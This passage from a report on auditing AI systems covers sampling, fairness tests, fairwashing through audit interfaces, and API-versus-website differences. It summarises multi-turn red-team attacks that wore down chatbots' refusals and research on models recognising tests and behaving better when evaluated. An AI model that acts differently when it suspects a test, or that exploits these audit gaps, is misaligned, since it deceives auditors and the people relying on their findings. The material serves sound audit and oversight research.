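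Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the audit. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between samples of what people upload to a social media platform and samples of what remains after moderation. Samples of uploads show which violations are common or new. Samples of what remains show what users still see, and so how well moderation works, but they omit everything the platform has already removed. The same distinction applies to the chatbot. If the filter blocks harmful replies before users see them, only the 200 unflagged harms reach people, and sampling unflagged traffic is the right way to count them. If the filter only marks conversations for later review, users received all 1,000. An auditor who does not know when the filter acts cannot tell whether the sample covers all the harm that reached users or only the part the filter missed.

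Records also disappear over time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research that found about 2% of Twitter posts became unavailable each month for the first 18 months, so a sample collected at the end of that period would lack roughly a third of the posts. The missing posts are unlikely to be typical, since platforms delete posts that break their rules. When Twitter removed Donald Trump's account, researchers also lost access to data linked to it, such as retweets. A badly chosen period also skews the sample. An audit of election disinformation that samples a quiet month will find little of it, so Sekwenz and colleagues recommend taking several samples that cover the weeks before elections and every member state's languages.

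European law already addresses some of this for online platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on such platforms, requires independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines at least once a year, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for those audits. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, auditors must use a representative sample, justify its size and how it was selected, and keep "detection risk" low, meaning the risk of overlooking a misstatement that bears on compliance. The rules do not specify what makes a sample representative, so auditors have to argue case by case that theirs is.

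Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 early reports by platforms and their auditors and found large differences between them. The accounting firm EY explained its method in the most detail. It typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and extended the check to at least 40 if it found an exception. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for choosing sample sizes but did not specify which ones, and its audit of the fashion retailer Zalando included a test of 16 user notices. Checking 25 items is a reasonable way to find out whether a company usually follows a procedure, such as answering complaints on time, but a poor way to find rare failures. A procedure that fails once in 100 cases would pass such a check 78% of the time. EY also did not report which attributes its auditors checked or which risks these related to, so readers cannot tell what the 25 items represent.

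A company can also withhold part of each record. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models for racial disparities. One model predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They audited each model with good data, then with data that had typical defects, and compared the results.

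Small samples often misled the simulated auditors when the true disparity was small. In one test the parole model slightly disadvantaged Black people, but in about a quarter of samples of 500 people it appeared to disadvantage white people. Missing attributes were a problem mainly when the disparity was large. If the auditor's records lacked one of the model's important inputs, the disparity looked smaller than it was. After the researchers deleted just 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important inputs, only 72% of the estimates fell within the range that the complete data gave. A missing attribute is harder for auditors to notice than a small sample or blank entries, because they often have no list of the model's inputs.

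The same experiments show that companies have some room to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues could remove several unimportant attributes from the parole data, and fewer from the insurance data, without changing the result. With a reasonably large and complete sample, the auditor was very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion.

### How far a chosen sample can mislead

Deliberate selection is easiest to study with a measure that regulators already use. The disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

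*disparate impact ratio = lower rate of favourable decisions / higher rate*

If a bank approves loans for 40% of men and 27% of women, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.27/0.40, or about 0.68. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The usual minimum is 0.8, which American hiring guidelines made familiar, so this bank would fail.

The auditor calculates the ratio from a sample, so whoever picks the people in the sample can influence the ratio. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) raised this problem by showing that a company could publish a subset of its decisions that looked both fair and representative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a dishonest company could gain when a supervising authority is checking. In that study's set-up, the company holds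 all the data and gives the auditor a sample to compute the ratio from, and the supervisor can compare the sample with the full data.

The supervisor compares the sample with the full data using representativeness tests, which check whether the sample could plausibly be a random draw from that data. In a typical test, the supervisor draws many random samples of the same size and measures how much each differs from the full data. The submitted sample fails if its difference is larger than that of 95% of the random samples. Lafargue and colleagues used seven such tests, based on four ways of measuring the difference. Some compared only each person's group and the decision they received, while others also compared everything else in the record.

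These tests have limited power because honest samples vary too. If the bank's auditor examined 100 men and 100 women chosen at random, the ratio would be 0.8 or higher about one time in five by chance. A supervisor who rejected every such sample would accuse many honest companies, so the test has to accept these samples, and a manipulated sample with the same ratio can also pass. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, fewer than 1% of honest samples would reach 0.8, so a sample that did would look suspicious.

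A test also has to compare the right attribute. Suppose the chatbot's auditor receives 1,000 conversations and a record of which ones the filter flagged. A random sample of the full traffic would include about 20 flagged conversations, and the chance that it would include none is about 1 in 600 million. A test on that attribute would therefore reveal that flagged conversations were missing, while a test that compared only length and language might not. If the sample lacked only the harmful conversations, even a perfect test would not help, because 90% of random samples of that size contain none either. Representativeness tests therefore protect an estimate of something common, such as an approval rate, much better than they protect a search for something rare.

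Lafargue and colleagues trained a model on each of seven standard datasets and set aside 20,000 people per dataset for the audit (5,000 for the Adult dataset). They then simulated eight strategies for a dishonest auditee and recorded the highest ratio in any sample that passed all seven tests.

| Dataset and what the model predicts | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
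|---|---|---|---|
| INC: income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| TRA: travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BAF: bank account fraud (artificial data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Adult: income, from an older census | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| MOB: mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| EMP: employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PUC: public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

All seven models violate the 0.8 standard. A dishonest auditee could have reached the threshold undetected on INC, TRA and BAF at either sample size, though only barely on TRA and BAF with the larger sample. It could not have done so on Adult, MOB, EMP or PUC at either size.

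INC and TRA were vulnerable because their true ratios were close to 0.8, so a small distortion was enough. BAF's true ratio was 0.35, but it was vulnerable because only about 1% of its cases are positive. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 positive cases, so the ratio can change a great deal while the sample as a whole looks normal. An auditor should therefore be most cautious about a sample from a company that reports a narrow pass or whose system rarely makes the decision being audited.

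On the other four datasets, the auditor would still have failed the model but could have misjudged how bad it was. In the full Adult data, the disadvantaged group received 30 favourable decisions for every 100 that an equally large advantaged group received. In the best undetected sample, the figure was 54.

These results come from the most successful of 100 attempts in each setting, by an auditee who knew which tests the supervisor would run. Lafargue and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the law may require the supervisor to disclose its methods. A company that did not know the tests, or feared the penalty for a failed attempt, would probably achieve less. A better strategy than the eight in the study might achieve more. The experiments show what manipulation an auditor would be unable to rule out, but not how often companies manipulate samples.

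Doubling the sample reduced the undetected gain on every dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the most effective protection in practice. Combining tests also helped, because samples that passed on one measure of difference often failed on another. The variety of the tests mattered more than their number. When the researchers dropped two of the seven tests, the results barely changed except on BAF, where the highest undetected ratio in a 20% sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

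Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Each of the seven tests wrongly rejects about 5% of honest samples. If the tests were independent, an honest sample would fail at least one about 30% of the time, but they overlap, so the real figure is lower. A supervisor can reduce it further by making each test more lenient, but more manipulated samples would then pass. A supervisor therefore has good reason to demand more data after a failed test, but only a weak basis for imposing a penalty.

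The researchers tried the same approach with a model that judged attractiveness in photographs of celebrities. The true ratio between people with and without heavy make-up was about 0.35. Ratios of 0.95 or more could pass with 10% samples, but none above 0.7 passed with 20% samples. They did not test text, so the size of the effect for chatbot conversations is unknown.

### Letting the auditor draw the cases

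The simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose the sample. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited company select it freely, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples. To draw the sample, an auditor needs a numbered list of all cases, a random selection that the company cannot predict or repeat, and a contractual or legal right to every case selected. The auditor can easily lose that last right, for example if the company may replace cases it considers too sensitive, which lets it partly choose the sample again.

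The company still controls the list, which can be incomplete by accident, or somebody can edit it after learning which cases the auditor wants. A cryptographic commitment prevents later editing. The company runs its records through a hash function to produce a short code, which it gives to the auditor. Any change to the records would change the code, and the code reveals nothing practical about their contents. The auditor draws the sample only after receiving the code, then checks that the records the company hands over match it. If the company learned the selection first, it could alter those records and commit to the altered version.

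*Mandato* (2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions in which every entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, and the operator regularly seals and timestamps a batch of entries. An auditor with the log and the seals can verify that nobody has removed or changed an entry, without trusting the operator. The log can contain codes in place of sensitive details, which the operator reveals only if an auditor needs them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for AI systems that assess funding applications. The log accepts new entries but makes any deletion detectable.

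A company can also commit to its model, which stops it from passing an audit with one model and then serving customers with another, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adapts the method to language models. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends random queries, and then demands proof that the answers came from the promised model. The provider has to store about a kilobyte of data for each word or word fragment, even for the largest open models, and can delete it after a set period.

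A commitment proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the log included every conversation. To check for omissions, the auditor needs an independent record, like METR's copy of the message board in the Hugging Face investigation. The auditor could create one by holding conversations with the chatbot under ordinary accounts and looking for them in the log later. If the log omitted 1% of conversations at random, 300 such conversations would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The check works less well if the omissions depend on content, unless the auditor's conversations resemble the omitted ones. A supervisor could also compare the number of logged conversations with the company's billing records.

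A supervisor with access to the full data can calculate a disparate impact ratio directly from all the decisions, so it does not need the auditee's sample for that purpose. This requires legal authority, secure storage and staff who understand the data, and it works only for harms that a computer can count. No supervisor can read 10 million conversations a day, so for harms that need human judgement, full access is mainly useful for checking that the list is complete and that the sample came from it.

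Some exclusions will remain, and the company should at least declare them. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors who could not get the data they needed must say so in their report. A declared exclusion lets the auditor calculate how much harm it could conceal. If the chatbot's company withholds the flagged 2%, that is 200,000 conversations a day, any of which could be harmful as far as the auditor knows. Reading more of the remaining 98% cannot bring the upper limit on harmful conversations below 200,000. If the auditor instead read 300 of the withheld conversations, chosen at random, and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 2,000 of the 200,000 were harmful. In this example, 1 in 250 of the withheld conversations is harmful, so the auditor would have a 70% chance of finding at least one.

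### Privacy, trade secrets and the auditor's own test cases

Companies object that complete logs contain personal data and reveal trade secrets, and both concerns are legitimate. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans, and a competitor could learn a lot from a bank's lending records. An auditor might write test cases instead of using the company's records, but would then have to guess who uses the system.

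An auditor who tests a model on the wrong population can get a badly wrong answer. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. The rate of positive predictions for Californian men and women differed by 0.01. The researchers then simulated an auditor who lacked the Californian data and used data from another American state instead. The auditor's estimate of the difference was off by about 0.13 on average, while the largest difference the researchers consider tolerable is 0.2. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfair.

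Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the error can be as large as the mismatch between the two populations. If 10% of the auditor's cases are of a type that never occurs among real users, and the system treats men and women very differently only in those cases, the estimated difference can be wrong by 0.10. A bigger sample would not reduce this error. The error can also conceal a harm if the real users include a type of person the auditor did not think of.

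Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose that the company supply disguised data. In their scheme, P2NIA, the auditor tells the company how many cases it wants and which group it is concerned about. The company runs its model on its own records and then either adds random errors to them or trains a generator to produce artificial records with similar statistics. The auditor calculates the fairness measure from this data and never sees a real person's record.

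Random errors do not have to bias the answer. Suppose the company keeps each yes-or-no entry with probability 0.75 and reverses it otherwise. If the true share of "yes" is *q*, the auditor will see a share of

*0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q*

An observed share of 40% means that the true share is about 30%, although no single entry is reliable. Smaller values of ε, a number called the privacy budget, add more noise and give stronger privacy protection. In the experiments, P2NIA was generally more accurate than an auditor who invented cases by choosing each attribute at random.

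That baseline is easy to beat, because real attributes, such as age and education, are correlated. The researchers also ran their main comparisons with ε set to 10. By their formula, the noise method then leaves a yes-or-no entry unchanged more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 73% when ε is 1. At lower values of ε, the estimates were less accurate, and on one dataset the artificial records gave unstable results.

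Zaccour and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about artificial data. They tested four generators, and whenever a racial disparity existed, the artificial records made it look smaller. One generator produced data that indicated equal treatment regardless of the truth. The results probably differ because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues instructed their generators to preserve the relationship between the protected group, the real outcome and the model's prediction. Artificial data that is adequate for a question the auditor asked in advance can therefore still be misleading for any other question.

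If the audit question is fixed in advance, a safer option is for the company to release a table that counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with a little random noise added to each count. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors could calculate disparities accurately from such tables even with ε as low as 0.05, provided the sample included more than 5,000 people. At that setting, the noise typically changes a count by about 20, which hardly matters in a count of 2,000 but would make a count of 50 unreliable. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used similar tables, without added noise, to examine the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. It had no access to the model, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

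Cryptography can also protect the individual records from the auditor. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a design in which the company commits to the queries it has answered, and the auditor, rather than the company, picks some at random from each demographic group. The company then proves mathematically that the certified model gave those answers. The auditor learns only broad demographic statistics and an upper limit on the model's size. In P2NIA, by contrast, the company labels, disguises and releases the data, so the auditor has to trust that it did so honestly.

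All these methods work for measurements that someone can specify beforehand. An auditor looking for unfamiliar harms in a chatbot's conversations has to read the conversations, because a table of counts will not include a harm that nobody has labelled. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want noisy tables to supplement access to individual records, not replace it. They point to the Digital Services Act, which gives auditors access to all relevant data and protects privacy when the results are published.

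## Harms that appear only outside the tested conditions

An auditor can draw a random sample of a system's behaviour and still miss harms, because the system may behave differently in real use. The auditor may be testing a different version of the product from the one users have, or may hold short conversations from new accounts when the harm takes months to develop. The model may also respond differently to inputs that resemble tests. In each case, a larger sample would measure behaviour under the test conditions more precisely, but it would still miss harms that appear only in real use.

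### The audit interface

A company can give auditors a dedicated interface where they submit their own cases and receive the system's decisions. The auditors then choose the cases, but the company still controls which system makes the decisions. It could connect the interface to a well-behaved substitute while using the original for customers. Researchers call this fairwashing when the substitute makes an unfair company look fair.

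Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only the answers from an audit interface cannot detect whether a company has manipulated them to appear fair. If no possible set of answers would pass the fairness test, every company fails and the audit is useless. If some set would pass, a dishonest company can give those answers, which would look exactly like a fair system's. The auditor can therefore certify the interface but not the product behind it, however many questions they ask.

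The researchers illustrated this with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women received a positive prediction 0.24 times as often as men, far below the usual minimum of 0.8. The simulated company changed some of the women's negative predictions to positive, but only on the audit interface. Once it had changed about 32% of the women's negative predictions, the model appeared to pass. For example, if the real model gives positive predictions to 50% of men and 12% of women, changing 32% of the women's negative predictions raises their rate to about 40%, which is 0.8 times the men's rate.

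An auditor can check for manipulation by comparing the company's answers with a second source that the company cannot adjust for the auditor, such as the website that ordinary customers use. The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, a hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for gender, while its public website accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a rule for French names that was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches on average, and would produce 13 or more less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is evidence of manipulation.

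In the simulation, the auditor had 750 queries. It detected the 32% manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of them for comparisons, and every time when it used about 340. These figures apply to one dataset and one kind of manipulation. Using more queries for comparisons leaves fewer for measuring fairness, so the auditor's estimate of the ratio becomes less precise.

The method fails if the company supplies the expected number of mismatches. If it persuaded the auditor that first names indicate gender only 75% of the time, 32 mismatches in 127 comparisons would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that can influence this estimate can always hide its manipulation, so the auditor must estimate the error rate from an outside source, such as a census. The method also requires that the company cannot recognise the auditor among its customers. The researchers say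 European rules focus on access to dedicated interfaces and do not address auditors' access to the public ones.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

Chatbot companies usually offer a model to programmers through a developer interface, or API, and to the public through a website or app. Testers prefer the API because they can automate tests on it cheaply. The website or app may add hidden instructions, filters, memory and a system that switches between models, so it can behave differently from the API even if nobody intends to mislead an auditor.

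Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six categories of harm from a Canadian online safety bill, including encouraging children to harm themselves, inciting violence and helping to make sexual deepfakes. For each of ten harmful objectives, another AI model opened with an innocent question and pushed towards the objective over as many as 20 turns. A separate model scored the replies, and an attack succeeded if the chatbot complied fully and in detail. They ran every attack three times in English and three times in French. They tested Meta AI only through its website because it had no public API.

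| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | not tested | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Altogether, 145 of the 420 attacks (35%) succeeded. The attacker model behaved like a determined user who knows how to wear down a chatbot's resistance, so this rate does not apply to ordinary conversations. The rate also differed greatly between companies.

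The differences between API and website are less clear. Those for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT's is larger, but the website and the API ran different models. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the website mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the more capable GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the website did better because of its safeguards or because of the model, but the API result was a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users would receive. Meta AI's low figure came largely from a filter that stopped 87% of the conversations, often at the harmless opening question. An auditor with access to the model alone would not have seen that filter.

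The results also varied between repetitions. In 27% of the combinations of product, interface, language and objective, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The attacker wrote new messages each time, so part of this variation came from the attacker rather than the chatbot. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, removed the attacker's variation by sending identical prompts to the API and the chatbot website within seconds of each other. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests, five times each. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some differences were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API on a test of whether a chatbot takes the user's side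 in a personal dispute even when the roles are reversed. The seven systems also ranked differently on the two interfaces, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

An auditor cannot easily correct for this gap. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions to API requests, the average size of the gap, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not remove it either. The researchers could not confirm that both interfaces ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from differences between models.

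Testing through the API can also make a model look worse than it is on the website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o's flattery, escalation and support for delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 did slightly better through the API. An auditor who used only the API would therefore have overestimated how much ChatGPT-5 improved on ChatGPT-4o.

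These differences make fairwashing harder to detect. Even an honest company's chatbot would produce many mismatches between the two interfaces, so the auditor would have to estimate how many to expect before treating any excess as suspicious. Testing the consumer product directly avoids this problem but is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies' systems or triggering their defences against automated use. At that pace, 30,000 test prompts would take 25 days of continuous testing. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated testing.

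### Long and personal histories

Wang et al. and Steel et al. both used new accounts so that earlier conversations would not affect the results. This is good experimental practice, but it misses any harm that depends on a user's history.

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that auditors should study the continuing interaction between a person and a system. A chatbot that adapts to its users has no single behaviour for an auditor to sample. Cha criticises three assumptions behind current audits: that an auditor can define harms without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harm does not change over time. For example, a user may at first welcome food recommendations based on their cultural background but later find them stereotyped, a change that a test of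 one reply would not record.

A company could respond by having the chatbot learn what each user considers harmful. Cha objects that users would then have to reveal more about themselves and keep correcting the system, and that this burden would fall most heavily on minorities, whom the system is more likely to misjudge. Cha would instead give users and communities ways to report harms as they occur and to influence how the system adapts.

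The argument concerns harms that people can notice and report. It is less helpful for harms that users welcome, such as a chatbot praising a delusion, or cannot see, such as getting worse advice than other people. Cha also doesn't estimate how many harms conventional audits miss for these reasons.

There is some evidence that a chatbot's behaviour changes even within a conversation. In the Canadian audit, chatbots mentioned a crisis line or similar service in 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm. They usually did so by the second turn, and in 86% of those 49 conversations by the fourth. A chatbot that had not mentioned a service by then rarely did so later, even as the requests became more explicit. In three of the 49 conversations, the chatbot still went on to provide the harmful content. An auditor who examined only the opening replies would have counted those three as safe.

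An auditor with access to complete logs could sample users instead of individual conversations and read each user's history in order. This would reveal gradual changes, but the sample would cover fewer people. If a harm develops in 1 user in 1,000, an auditor who reads 100 conversations from each of 300 users would read 30,000 conversations and have only a 26% chance of including anyone affected.

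A dispute over ChatGPT for Teens illustrates how an account's history can affect a test. OpenAI launched this set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. If a parent links their account to a teenager's, OpenAI promises to alert the parent to certain dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch. The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, which receives some industry funding, including from the OpenAI Foundation, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for children.

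To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers then played teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. They spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent account received an alert. The Indian Express reports that this part of the study used 607 prompts.

Accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account received 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis resources. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account received 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and produced two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on its topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seemed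 to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager said.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it gave the testers a different explanation: two accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work. A spokesperson later argued in the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

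The published figures do not settle the dispute, because Common Sense Media did not say how many accounts were in each group. If 12 accounts had been ready to send alerts and none did, the testers could rule out an alert rate above about 22% with 95% confidence. With four such accounts, they could rule out only rates above about 53%. The alerts on older accounts do not distinguish between the explanations either, because those accounts had longer histories and had also been linked for much longer than three hours.

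A better test would make the same disclosure on new accounts that had been linked for a day and on accounts with months of ordinary homework questions. If neither group produced alerts, the delay could not explain the missing alerts.

The new accounts may therefore have produced a false finding about how alerts normally work. But OpenAI's explanation does not account for an alert that arrived three days late, and a parent who has just linked an account would probably not expect three hours without protection. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the dispute arose. An auditor can reduce the risk of such errors by asking the company in advance what a safeguard needs to work, then testing it with and without those conditions. The company's answer can be wrong or self-serving, so the auditor should check it by experiment.

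### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor will underestimate how often it causes harm.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real, but in only 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the true rate.

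In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three major companies did better than its predecessors.

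These scores probably overstate how often a model recognises a test during ordinary work, because the researchers asked directly. The study also could not rule out that a model hid its ability by answering dishonestly. Still, the tests that developers rely on can be very easy to identify. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from several kinds of conventional test, and it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each kind as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

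Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, although Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

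Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that these rates may be unreliable for this reason. It also cites research in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed the model's rate of covert misbehaviour. How much this effect distorts an ordinary audit is uncertain. An audit could also overstate misbehaviour, as Li and colleagues point out, because a model may behave worse if it believes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

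Some evaluators have already withheld results or conclusions because of this problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which omits the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment for the same reason. Declining is more honest than issuing a clean report, but it leaves the public without a conclusion.

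The most promising remedy is to build tests from real use. In the method of Williams and colleagues described earlier, a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older one. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.007% of the replayed conversations, compared with 27% of conventional tests for scheming.

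Replaying is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its actions depend on files and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the auditor is looking for. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 12% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had a copy of the original code, past responses and read-only access to online services.

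An outside auditor rarely has such material. Public conversations are a substitute, but they may contain traces of the model that took part. Li and colleagues found that conversations with Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tested than conversations with GPT or Gemini models did. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the difference. An auditor who replays another company's conversations could therefore unknowingly make a test easier or harder to recognise. A recent sample from the company's own logs would be best, and the auditor should draw it, for the reasons given in the previous section.

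### Auditing after release

Replayed conversations come from the past, so they cannot include harms from new features or new user habits. An auditor who returns after release can examine the actual product and its current users, and can check earlier predictions. Such a check showed the large error, described earlier, in OpenAI's prediction of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator. OpenAI has also used AI models to review millions of real conversations, and reports that the models found some problems that users seemed unable to notice.

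Audit results can also become outdated quickly. Google released a new Gemini model during the Canadian audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated their API tests. The overall success rate of attacks rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successes fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12 for attacks involving self-harm and rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 for those involving the bullying of children. The samples are small, but changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Kirgis and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's API models twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed although its name had stayed the same. A certificate that names a product but not a date or version could therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

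The computing cost of repeating an audit can be very low. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API charges for the whole project, including discarded attempts. That figure excludes the university computer that ran the attacker model and, more importantly, the researchers' time. The websites were free to use, but testing them required logged-in accounts and software that imitated a person using a browser. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy each message into ChatGPT by hand.

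Human reading is the larger expense if the auditor searches real conversations for rare harms. At the reading speed assumed earlier, reading a new sample of 30,000 conversations every month would take about six full-time staff. AI reviewers would be much cheaper, but the auditor would have to check how many harms they miss. Continuous access to conversations also creates a lasting privacy risk, and the auditor would find each harm only after it had reached at least one user.

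Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The anytime-valid tests described earlier can keep the total risk at 5%, but they generally need more evidence to establish a failure, so a real deterioration may take longer to confirm.

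## Whether the auditor recognises a harm in the material examined

A reviewer can read a harmful conversation and pass it as harmless. The dangerous step in a set of chemistry instructions may look routine to anyone who is not a chemist, and reviewers lose focus after reading hundreds of harmless conversations. The sample sizes given so far assume that reviewers never make such mistakes.

### What an imperfect reviewer costs

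Write *s* for the share of harms in the material that the reviewer recognises, which statisticians call sensitivity. If harms occur at rate *p*, the reviewer notices them at rate *p* times *s*, so

*chance of noticing no harm = (1 − ps)ⁿ*

If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who always recognises it must read about 30,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once. A reviewer who recognises it 70% of the time (*s* = 0.7) must read about 42,800, and one who recognises it 30% of the time (*s* = 0.3) must read about 100,000.

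This formula assumes that misses are random, so a reviewer who misses one example of a harm may well notice the next. But a reviewer may consistently miss some types of harm. If a reviewer always recognises seven of ten equally common types and never recognises the other three, the average *s* is still 0.7, but the reviewer could read every conversation in the log without noticing those three types.

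Reviewers also raise false alarms. If the reviewer with an *s* of 0.7 wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 300 false alarms and two correct flags. Somebody then has to do a second check to find the two correct ones. Reviewers can increase *s* by flagging anything slightly doubtful, but this leaves more flags to check.

### Second reviewers and shared errors

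If two reviewers each miss 30% of harms and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. In practice, a case that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for the next. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recall a well-known software experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. If two reviewers miss a harm with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

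*chance that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))*

With *a* and *b* at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a harm is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.195. The second reviewer raises the share of harms caught from 70% to about 80%, instead of the 91% expected if their misses were independent. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

For a panel of *n* reviewers, the effective number of independent reviewers is

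*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

This correction also applies to clustered conversations. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two.

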